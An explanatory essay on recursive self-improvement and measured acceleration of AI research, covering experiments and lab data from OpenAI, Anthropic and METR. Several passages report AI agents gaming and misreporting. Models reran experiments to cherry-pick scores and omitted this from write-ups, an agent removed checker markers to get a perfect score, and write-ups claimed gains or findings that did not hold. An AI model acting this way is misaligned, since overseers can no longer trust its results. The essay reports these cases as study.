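Exponential growth with rising research effort is therefore evidence that the old feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself. Whether a loop with automated researchers would also be too weak depends on how fast the technology grew compared with the effort. The answer is yes for one of the two examples and no for the other, so researchers have to estimate r for AI software separately.

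Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, argues that progress can accelerate even while each improvement takes more work, because writing, printing and computer networks let more people work at once and avoid repeating what others have done. Sunehag reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a stricter case, in which each system helps produce a successor that can make comparable further improvements with less work. The history of chips would not count as recursive self-improvement under this definition.

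### Researchers that can be copied

AI could restore the link between better technology and more researchers, which broke in the 20th century. A human researcher takes about 25 years to raise and train, and no discovery shortens that by much. Copying a trained AI model takes minutes if a computer is free to run the copy, and more efficient software lets the same computers run more copies.

Copying agents would also avoid one of the delays behind Brooks's law. If a company duplicated an agent that already knew a project, its colleagues would not have to spend a month training the copy. But the copies would still have to keep one another informed, and they would tend to make the same mistakes.

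The number of copies depends on hardware, much as the population in Kremer's model depends on food. A better chip design adds no researchers until factories make the chips, so the 43 percent in the table is not a forecast, even though r for chips is high.

### Past leaps in intelligence as social change

Kremer counts people and ideas but says little about how people organize themselves. Evans and colleagues focus on organization in their 2026 essay in *Science*. They argue that none of the earlier leaps in intelligence came from better individual brains. Among primates, intelligence increased with the size of the social group. Language then let people pass on what they knew, so that no generation had to rediscover everything. The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls this the cultural ratchet. In this view, language models are the latest step in this process because they learn from centuries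 of human writing.

Evans and colleagues report that even single reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, work through hard problems in something like a debate, in which different perspectives question and correct one another. Training that rewarded only correct answers made models do this more. The researchers attribute the models' advantage on hard problems to these debates, based on tests in which they strengthened them. But all the perspectives come from the same trained network, and the benefit may come mainly from checking one's work, which a person can also do alone.

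The essay concludes that the next leap will come from societies of people and AI agents, and that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. An agent with a hard problem might create a group of copies, and each copy could create its own group for a difficult part. Evans's earlier studies of small, disruptive teams and of stagnation in large fields, both co-written, give reasons for caution. The essay partly allows for this by calling for designed hierarchy, division of labor and structured disagreement. It does not estimate how much such designs would improve returns as the number of agents grows.

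In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Petter Holme raises the friendly objection that groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence. Holme cites the diminishing returns of academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale. Perhaps a surplus of intelligence over stupidity brought humanity to its present state of knowledge, and the two now cancel out. If so, AI agents trained on that knowledge would reach the same limit. Holme doesn't claim to know whether this is true, but thinks people should find out before going further.

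The evidence is more consistent with progress getting harder than with progress stopping. Chip research came to need 18 times as much effort for each doubling, but the doublings continued. Large scientific fields produced more disruptive papers in total, though these were a much smaller share of their papers. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also shows that agents trained on human knowledge can go beyond it, at least in mathematics.

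Holme's other objection is harder to answer. He suggests that people should stop relying on analogies with human society, because AI systems may become less and less like people. This objection applies to analogies both for and against an intelligence explosion. François Chollet infers from the steady progress of civilization that AI will not explode, while the long acceleration Kremer describes suggests that it could. Both arguments rely on a history in which every new researcher was a human who had to be raised and educated.

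## Experiments in which AI improves AI

In a growing number of experiments, AI systems do research to improve AI, so the results don't depend on analogies with human history. Most of these systems improved, but a system can improve for many rounds without getting better at making improvements.

### A test for compounding

A feedback loop compounds only if each improved system is better than the last at making the next improvement, over several rounds and with the same resources. This is essentially the strict definition of recursive self-improvement that Sunehag uses. A single step, called positive recursive gain, can also be a larger improvement for the same work. Either way, the old system must have helped produce the new one.

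Experiments must measure each improvement relative to the system that made it. An agent that solves 40 percent of a benchmark will probably reach 50 percent sooner than one that solves 20 percent, because it has less far to go. Experiments must also use the same evaluator and count work the same way in every round.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents. They use "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. A fixed improver may produce better and better agents without getting better at improving them.

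Sunehag's criterion matches the threshold r = 1 when software research is fully automated and runs on fixed hardware. In the accelerating example, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, each doubling of software efficiency needs 13 percent less hardware than the previous doubling to finish in the same time. With β = 0.625, each doubling needs 19 percent more hardware than the previous one, and the loop does not meet the criterion.

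The result can also depend on whether we count human or machine work. Suppose one improvement takes 100 days of human work and 20 days of machine work, done in parallel, and the next takes 40 human days and 60 machine days. The time needed falls from 100 days to 60, although machine work has tripled. If a third improvement takes 20 human days and 180 machine days, the time needed rises to 180 days. Progress can speed up while AI takes over human work, then slow down once machine work becomes the bottleneck.

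METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot close to the comparison Sunehag asks for. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot compares only two models and doesn't show how much the older one helped to build the newer one.

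### Self-play in games

The best-known loop of this kind is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. It repeats four steps:

1. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search program looks ahead from those moves and usually finds a better one than the network would have chosen by itself.
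3. The system plays many games against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network to imitate the search and to predict the winners. The next search then starts from a better network.

Search makes the teacher stronger than the student. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go, ended with an Elo rating of about 3,055 when the network played alone and 5,185 when it could search.

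In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, after four hours and about 300,000 training steps. The remaining 400,000 steps added comparatively little. Each network learned from stronger play than the one before, but the gains per step shrank, so the improvement did not compound. People wrote the learning procedure and the search, neither of which changed during training, and AlphaZero's skill at chess could not help it design a better version of itself.

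Self-play also had a perfect measure of success, which most AI research lacks. The rules determine who has won every game, and a system cannot get credit for a win without actually winning.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Coding agents are a more promising case, because building a better coding agent is partly a matter of writing better code. Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It starts with a single agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. Each round then goes as follows:

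1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring high scores and few descendants.
2. A language model studies the parent's failures and suggests a change.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of real software bugs, up from 20 percent. The average gain was about 0.4 percentage points per round, though many rounds brought no improvement. The best agents had acquired more precise ways of editing files and compared several attempts before choosing one. A run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

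For comparison, the researchers also ran a version in which the agent making the changes stayed fixed, and gains tapered off sooner. Improved agents therefore seem to have been better at producing further improvements, which is some of the most direct evidence for recursive gain so far.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), however, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that a coding agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants (the modified versions derived from it) will do. When they chose which agents to modify based on their descendants' results, they got better agents with less computing time.

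The original system also kept part of its search process fixed, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In *Hyperagents* (2026), Jenny Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite the procedure for making new agents as well. The agents added a memory and a way of tracking performance, which helped even on kinds of tasks for which they had not evolved, so the procedure for improving agents had itself improved. The underlying language model stayed the same throughout, and nobody has shown that such gains continue for many generations.

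### Faster training code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, has produced results that were used in training real models. People supply a program, mark the parts that may change, and write a function that scores the result. Gemini models propose changes, the system runs and scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for further proposals.

One of its discoveries was a better way to split up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini. This made the operation 23 percent faster on average and cut total training time by 1 percent. By Amdahl's law, the operation must have taken only about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could have cut the total by only about 5 percent.

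Gemini helped to train Gemini through AlphaEvolve, so the feedback loop is real, but it is weak. The developers called the gains moderate and wrote that each round takes months. If every round cut training time by 1 percent, halving it would take 69 rounds, or about 17 years at four rounds a year. The 1 percent excludes AlphaEvolve's efficiency gains in other parts of Google's computing.

Automated experiment loops are much faster. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a simple loop called autoresearch. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks its prediction error. It keeps the change if the error fell and undoes it otherwise. An agent tried roughly 700 changes to Karpathy's own code in about two days and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2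 by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Someone who tries 700 changes will find a few that look good by luck. These changes also worked on a larger model than the one used in the search, which makes luck a less likely explanation. They made the small model faster to train but did not improve the agent that found them.

The AI company Prime Intellect ran a longer test on a similar task, in which agents tried to train a small model in as few steps as possible. The baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. The agents had no internet access, because in earlier experiments they had struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps from paying too much attention to existing submissions. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models. They chose better experiments, carried them out more carefully and interpreted noisy results better. None of the agents found a fundamentally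 new method.

The gap between models suggests that general progress in AI also produces models that are better at improving AI. It doesn't establish a feedback loop, because the experiments didn't create the better models.

Some projects apply the improvement loop to the AI that proposes the improvements. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* describes an independent project that trains a 14-billion-parameter model on the results of the changes it proposes to Karpathy's code. After 495 training steps, the error settled at about 1.025 bits per byte of text. Because the model always worked on the same code, it may have learned which edits suit that code without becoming a better researcher. AIDE2, another system in the survey by Kirgis and colleagues, changes the tools and instructions of an experiment loop. It guards against this problem by keeping the changes that score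 better on separate benchmarks.

### Training on a model's own output

A language model can also produce the training data for its successor. Repeatedly training models only on such data tends to make them worse, an effect called model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a small language model on text from the one before. Rare content disappeared first. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

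A bell curve shows how this happens. Suppose you draw 100 numbers from it, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and so on. In each round, the usual fitting method underestimates the variance by 1 percent on average, because a sample tends to miss the extremes. Nothing corrects this error, so it compounds, and after 100 rounds only about 37 percent of the variance is left on average.

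Model collapse depends on discarding the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer et al., 2024) compared two policies in a simple linear model. The error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each generation's output replaces the previous data, but never exceeds 1.65 times its first-round value if the output is added to the original data. Reliable filtering also helps, for example when a program keeps only solutions that pass a test. AI companies can do both, so model collapse is not a general barrier to self-improvement, although avoiding it only keeps models from getting worse.

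A self-improvement loop needs new problems and a way to check the answers. *R-Zero* (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, tries to get both from one model. One copy writes mathematics problems at the edge of what a second copy can solve, and the second copy trains on them, using its own most common answer to each problem as the answer key. Over three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a set of mathematics benchmarks rose from 49.2 to 54.7 percent, with most of the gain in the first round. As the problems got harder, the answer key became less reliable, and the share of its answers that were correct fell from 79 to 63 percent.

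### Research questions without an easy score

In most of these loops, the AI has a numerical score to improve. In ordinary research, people also have to decide what to try, what would count as evidence, and when to give up on an idea.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that leaves more of these decisions to the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared their results with those of SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

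On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training. At equal training time it achieved 15 percent, and even that seems to have come from known techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, contrary to the claim in its write-up.

Newer models that had probably read about SDPO during training did better but still did not fully reproduce it. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method, while Fable 5.1 gave up after several failed experiments. Even when given the paper's text, Fable 5 could not match the published result. So the agents had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

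The comparison is somewhat harsh, because SDPO is a published success, and human researchers also have many ideas that lead nowhere and never become papers. SDPO is also only one method. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

Kirgis and colleagues tested still more open-ended work. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use per paper, and computers for experiments. The papers' original authors reviewed the results as if for a conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

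The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but bias can't explain all of the agents' failures. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They rejected promising ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented these weak negative results as findings.

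### How weak judgment breaks a loop

A self-improvement loop keeps the changes that its judge accepts. Suppose a good change improves a system by 1 percent and a bad one makes it 0.5 percent worse, and the judge accepts 90 percent of the good changes and 20 percent of the bad ones. If a fifth of all proposals are good, the system gains 0.10 percent per proposal on average. As easy improvements run out, good proposals become rarer. Once fewer than a tenth are good, the system gets worse, even if the judge is as accurate as before. The judge therefore has to improve along with the rest of the system for the gains to continue.

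AI judges that favor their own output make it harder for AI to improve AI. An improvement loop with such a judge would reject good outside ideas and stop searching once it had produced a mediocre answer. Greater capability may not remove this bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased toward their own output and were sometimes more biased.

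The problem remains when results are scored numerically, because agents can mistake noise for progress or exploit it. In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will look about 1.5 points better than average. The transcripts show that the models recognized that keeping the best results would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up.

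Self-modifying agents can also cheat on the test that scores them. One experiment, a side project with the Darwin Gödel Machine, aimed to stop an agent from inventing the results of tools it had never used. One of the agent's descendants got a perfect score by removing the markers the checking program relied on. Sunehag gives a simpler example, a program that passes every test because it has memorized the answers. If memorizing answers takes less work than solving the problem, a system that gets better at passing the test may get worse at the real task.

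*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a less dramatic failure of judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave those two newer models and four others tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

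Better criticism alone would not fix these problems. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that human experts later found, and they never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of review. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers when they should have redesigned the research.

### The parts that stay fixed

All these experiments hold important parts of the loop constant, partly to save money and partly to make the results interpretable.

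| Experiment | What AI changed | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The network's strengths of connection | Learning procedure, search method, rules |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Language model, benchmarks, part of the search |
| AlphaEvolve | Selected pieces of code | Scoring functions, most of the training process |
| Autoresearch | Training code of a small model | The agent, five-minute trials, the score |
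| Epoch AI's SDPO test | Training method | Agent's model, computing budget, goal |

Diminishing returns are therefore hard to interpret. A loop that is allowed to change only an agent's tools will run out of useful changes, which is weak evidence about a company that also trains a new model every few months. Good results can overstate the gains to expect at the frontier, since a fixed benchmark or a small model may offer easy improvements that are no longer available there.

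Even a fixed model can sometimes learn from practice. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that two Gemini 4 models and Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. If practice helped in the same way with research, experiments that restart the agent for every task would underestimate what the agent can do. However, learning a game is very different from learning to make better models.

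The loops are also too short to reveal acceleration. Karpathy's 11 percent gain would have to recur six times for training speed to double, and we would need several doublings to see whether each took less time than the last. A decisive experiment would retrain the underlying model in every round, with the same budget each time, and compare the results with those of an otherwise identical process in which the original model did the research throughout. This would be extremely expensive with large models.

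In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training stages of another model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. This is closer to AI building AI than editing a training script is. But Luna is smaller than Sol, so the project did not produce a better successor that could take over the next round. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places every model in the family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

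## Measured acceleration inside AI laboratories

AI companies regularly retrain large models, and their staff use each new model to help build the next. The companies' data can't isolate the effect of this feedback as cleanly as an experiment could, because the companies also keep hiring people and buying chips, and they have no comparison group that works without AI. But the data come from the real process at full scale. OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements in 2026, and Anthropic let METR study its internal records.

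These measurements cover four different things:

1. Delegation is the work that researchers hand to AI.
2. Automation is the part of that work that AI completes without help.
3. Research output is the useful work that researchers get done with AI's help.
4. Progress is how fast new models become more capable.

A big increase in one of these measures can go with a small increase in the next. For example, delegation to agents could grow a hundredfold without much effect on progress if researchers gave them lots of tasks that weren't worth doing before.

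### Delegation

OpenAI published its first detailed measurements in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026). At the start of the year, the median member of its research organization used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median member used more than $600 worth of them a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. In November, OpenAI's follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000.

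Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures running time, not research output. Six hours an agent spends on a wrong idea count as much as six hours spent finding a serious bug. If a researcher has three agents attempt the same repair and keeps one version, the running time triples but produces only one repair.

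OpenAI also sorted the agents' tokens by type of work. In January, most went into code for research and infrastructure. By August, every type had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny share. Token counts may understate the agents' role in planning, because deciding to drop a project takes far fewer words than writing its code. Still, OpenAI says people set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

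Changes in the company's technical support are better evidence than token use that agents replace human work. Token use can rise without saving anybody time, but colleagues who have fewer questions to answer can do other work. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels where other teams answer them. Several teams that held office hours to help with experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

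### Automation

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeed at their tasks, and groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. OpenAI reports that the agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the software that runs trained models.

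Such percentages limit how much time the agents can save. Suppose a researcher divides the week equally between monitoring and serving code, and agents complete 79 percent of the monitoring and 25 percent of the code. The researcher still has to do 48 percent of the work, so the week's work goes at most 2.1 times as fast. If checking the agents' work takes a quarter as long as doing it, the speed-up falls to 1.6 times. Time spent fixing failed attempts would lower it further.

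The doubling since March is also hard to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate. If they learn which tasks suit agents, the success rate rises even when the agents stay the same. The rate understates the agents' improvement if researchers give harder tasks to better agents.

Real work seems to be harder for agents than test tasks of the same length. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent chance of completing METR test tasks nearly five hours long. OpenAI's agents used considerably newer models, but their success rate on shorter real tasks was still slightly below 50 percent in October 2026. Differences in how the two organizations judge success may explain part of this gap.

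Longer tasks also need more supervision. In OpenAI's data through July, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. OpenAI nevertheless said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

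### The example of AI-written code

Automating programming can speed up research by less than the share of automated code suggests. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its products and research systems, according to Tom's Hardware. If engineers only wrote code and every line took the same effort, this would make them five times as fast. But they also decide what to build, review Claude's code and wait for experiments to finish.

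In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in the years before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. Agents may use more lines for the same job, and engineers may ask for programs they would not have bothered to write by hand.

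Anthropic also reports that by May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up from 26 percent six months earlier. In another internal test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

The second test shows a large difference between models, but a 52-fold gain is possible only if the starting code is very inefficient. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, working on code that Google's engineers had already optimized. Tom's Hardware also notes that nobody outside Anthropic audited these figures and that the company published them days after filing to go public.

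### Estimating researchers' output

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defines one measure of the gain in output from AI, "serial labor acceleration". A value of 4 means that the company would do equally well without AI if its technical employees could do four hours of work in every hour, at everything from coding to meetings. Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain from Mythos Preview at about 4, but Redwood thought a true value that high was very unlikely.

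People's estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable and depend on what they are asked. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and they expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. METR gives reasons to suspect that even the estimates of value are too high.

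METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to calculate the gain from the eightfold increase in code. The argument assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. Suppose researchers used to split their time equally between coding and other work, and every piece of research needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding then took no time, they could do only twice as much other work and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that code can partly replace other work, for example when a researcher tests five ideas instead of spending a week deciding which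 is best.

In a common economic model that allows such substitution, output is proportional to the square root of code multiplied by other work, so eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output. Every model Kwa tried gave more than a twofold gain, but some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions. A reader replied to Kwa's essay that the conclusion could fail if a team uses the extra code to test many more product ideas but still finds good ones only about as often as before.

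### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of faster progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

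Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. The main measurement compares how fast scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose before and after October 2025.

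| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's judgment from all its evidence | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously would have in nearly two. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choices such as which models to include and how to model task difficulty.

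The assumption about difficulty matters because capability has no natural unit. If a new model solves problems that its predecessor could not, the size of the gain depends on how much harder those problems are. The further apart in difficulty the hardest problems are assumed to be, the larger the recent gain appears. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the public benchmark data alone are compatible with either almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling of the pace.

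Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including those developers' models could hide some of the real gain.

### A lasting change or a single jump

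An estimate of acceleration also depends on where the faster period begins. When Anthropic fitted its own trend in April 2026, the pace rose 1.9-fold if the break was placed at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3-fold if it was placed at Opus 4.6. The later break was only two months before Mythos Preview, so one unusually strong model largely determined the new slope. Brinsa adds that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a stretch before late 2025, which could exaggerate the change.

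In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the newer internal models rule out the possibility that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. That would be a reasonable conclusion from the released models alone. Including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. This makes it less likely that the investigators' expectations biased their finding.

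Even so, a comparison of two periods can show only that the pace rose once, and Anthropic's staff and computing power grew throughout.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. The remaining possible explanations are AI assistance, hiring and other changes in how the company works. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

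The 80 percent is AI's share of the increase in pace. If Anthropic is progressing exactly twice as fast as before, then without AI it would be progressing 1.2 times as fast. METR describes the estimate as substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up to credit to AI.

The interviews give mixed evidence. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that some experiments used to seem not worth a day or two of setup, and that people now try far more ideas with AI. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff also described early signs of AI working more autonomously in some parts of model training, but for now AI mostly helps people do research.

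In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, staff estimated that the company's best internal model sped up their own work about 12-fold on average. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence. An engineer who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still wait just as long for the result.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

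METR's AECI estimates and their ranges are public, but its overall judgment that progress has about doubled draws partly on redacted evidence. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are redacted. According to Mowshowitz, its analysis of possible bottlenecks is also redacted, although METR was able to say that it saw no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

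The missing evidence probably wouldn't settle the matter by itself. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations are very unsure how to combine it. But outsiders can't check whether METR chose well among those interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this problem but defended the redactions, saying the material was commercially sensitive. McCandlish also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

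Anthropic's August report shows why access to private versions matters. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

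The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic uses it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models. The policy sets a threshold of progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if automation is a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

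### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra explains that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

First, progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress, or 0.5 units a year out of 1. For total progress to double to 2 units a year while compute still contributes 0.5, algorithms have to contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast.

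Second, researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experimental compute are equally important, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. Tripling that pace without extra compute would take nine times the labor. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, which allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

The same formulas also work in the other direction. The table assumes that algorithms previously contributed half of all progress and shows the effect that speeding up researchers by various amounts would have at first.

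| Speed-up of researchers | Source of the figure | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | Square-root model of eight times the code | 1.7 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast |
| 4 times | Anthropic staff on Mythos Preview | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | Needed to double overall progress | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | Slack polls in October | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

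The required speed-up grows with time, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra therefore suggests that Anthropic may now need about a 10-fold speed-up to sustain twice the old pace. Like Redwood Research's measure, this figure refers to researchers working faster, and Cotra thinks no amount of extra hiring could probably have achieved the same speed-up.

Cotra is surprised by how closely this figure matches the Slack polls. The match is weak support, because the calculation is sensitive to how much labor matters relative to experimental compute. With an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, a 12-fold speed-up of researchers makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.7, progress is 3.3 times as fast. The polls could therefore fit almost any result in METR's range.

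OpenAI's researchers have run more experiments per person in 2026, with a record in August, but the company notes that its available compute has also grown significantly. It expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than its measures of coding and agent use, because researchers will spend more and more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

### The public trend

Public benchmark scores can be used to check for acceleration without relying on the companies' private data. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, it would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 168 by November 2026, so Fable 5.2 arrived five or six months early.

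The gain of 24 points in 15 months is 19 points a year, or about 1.4 times the earlier trend. That happens to match METR's estimate for models from all developers, but the comparison is crude because it uses only two models and the later one set a record. Individual scores are also uncertain. The table behind Epoch AI's ECI trend gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3, plus or minus about 4.4 points, which is nearly four months of progress at the usual pace. GPT-6.2 Astra, from a different company, roughly tied Fable 5.2 a few days later, which gives the high score some support.

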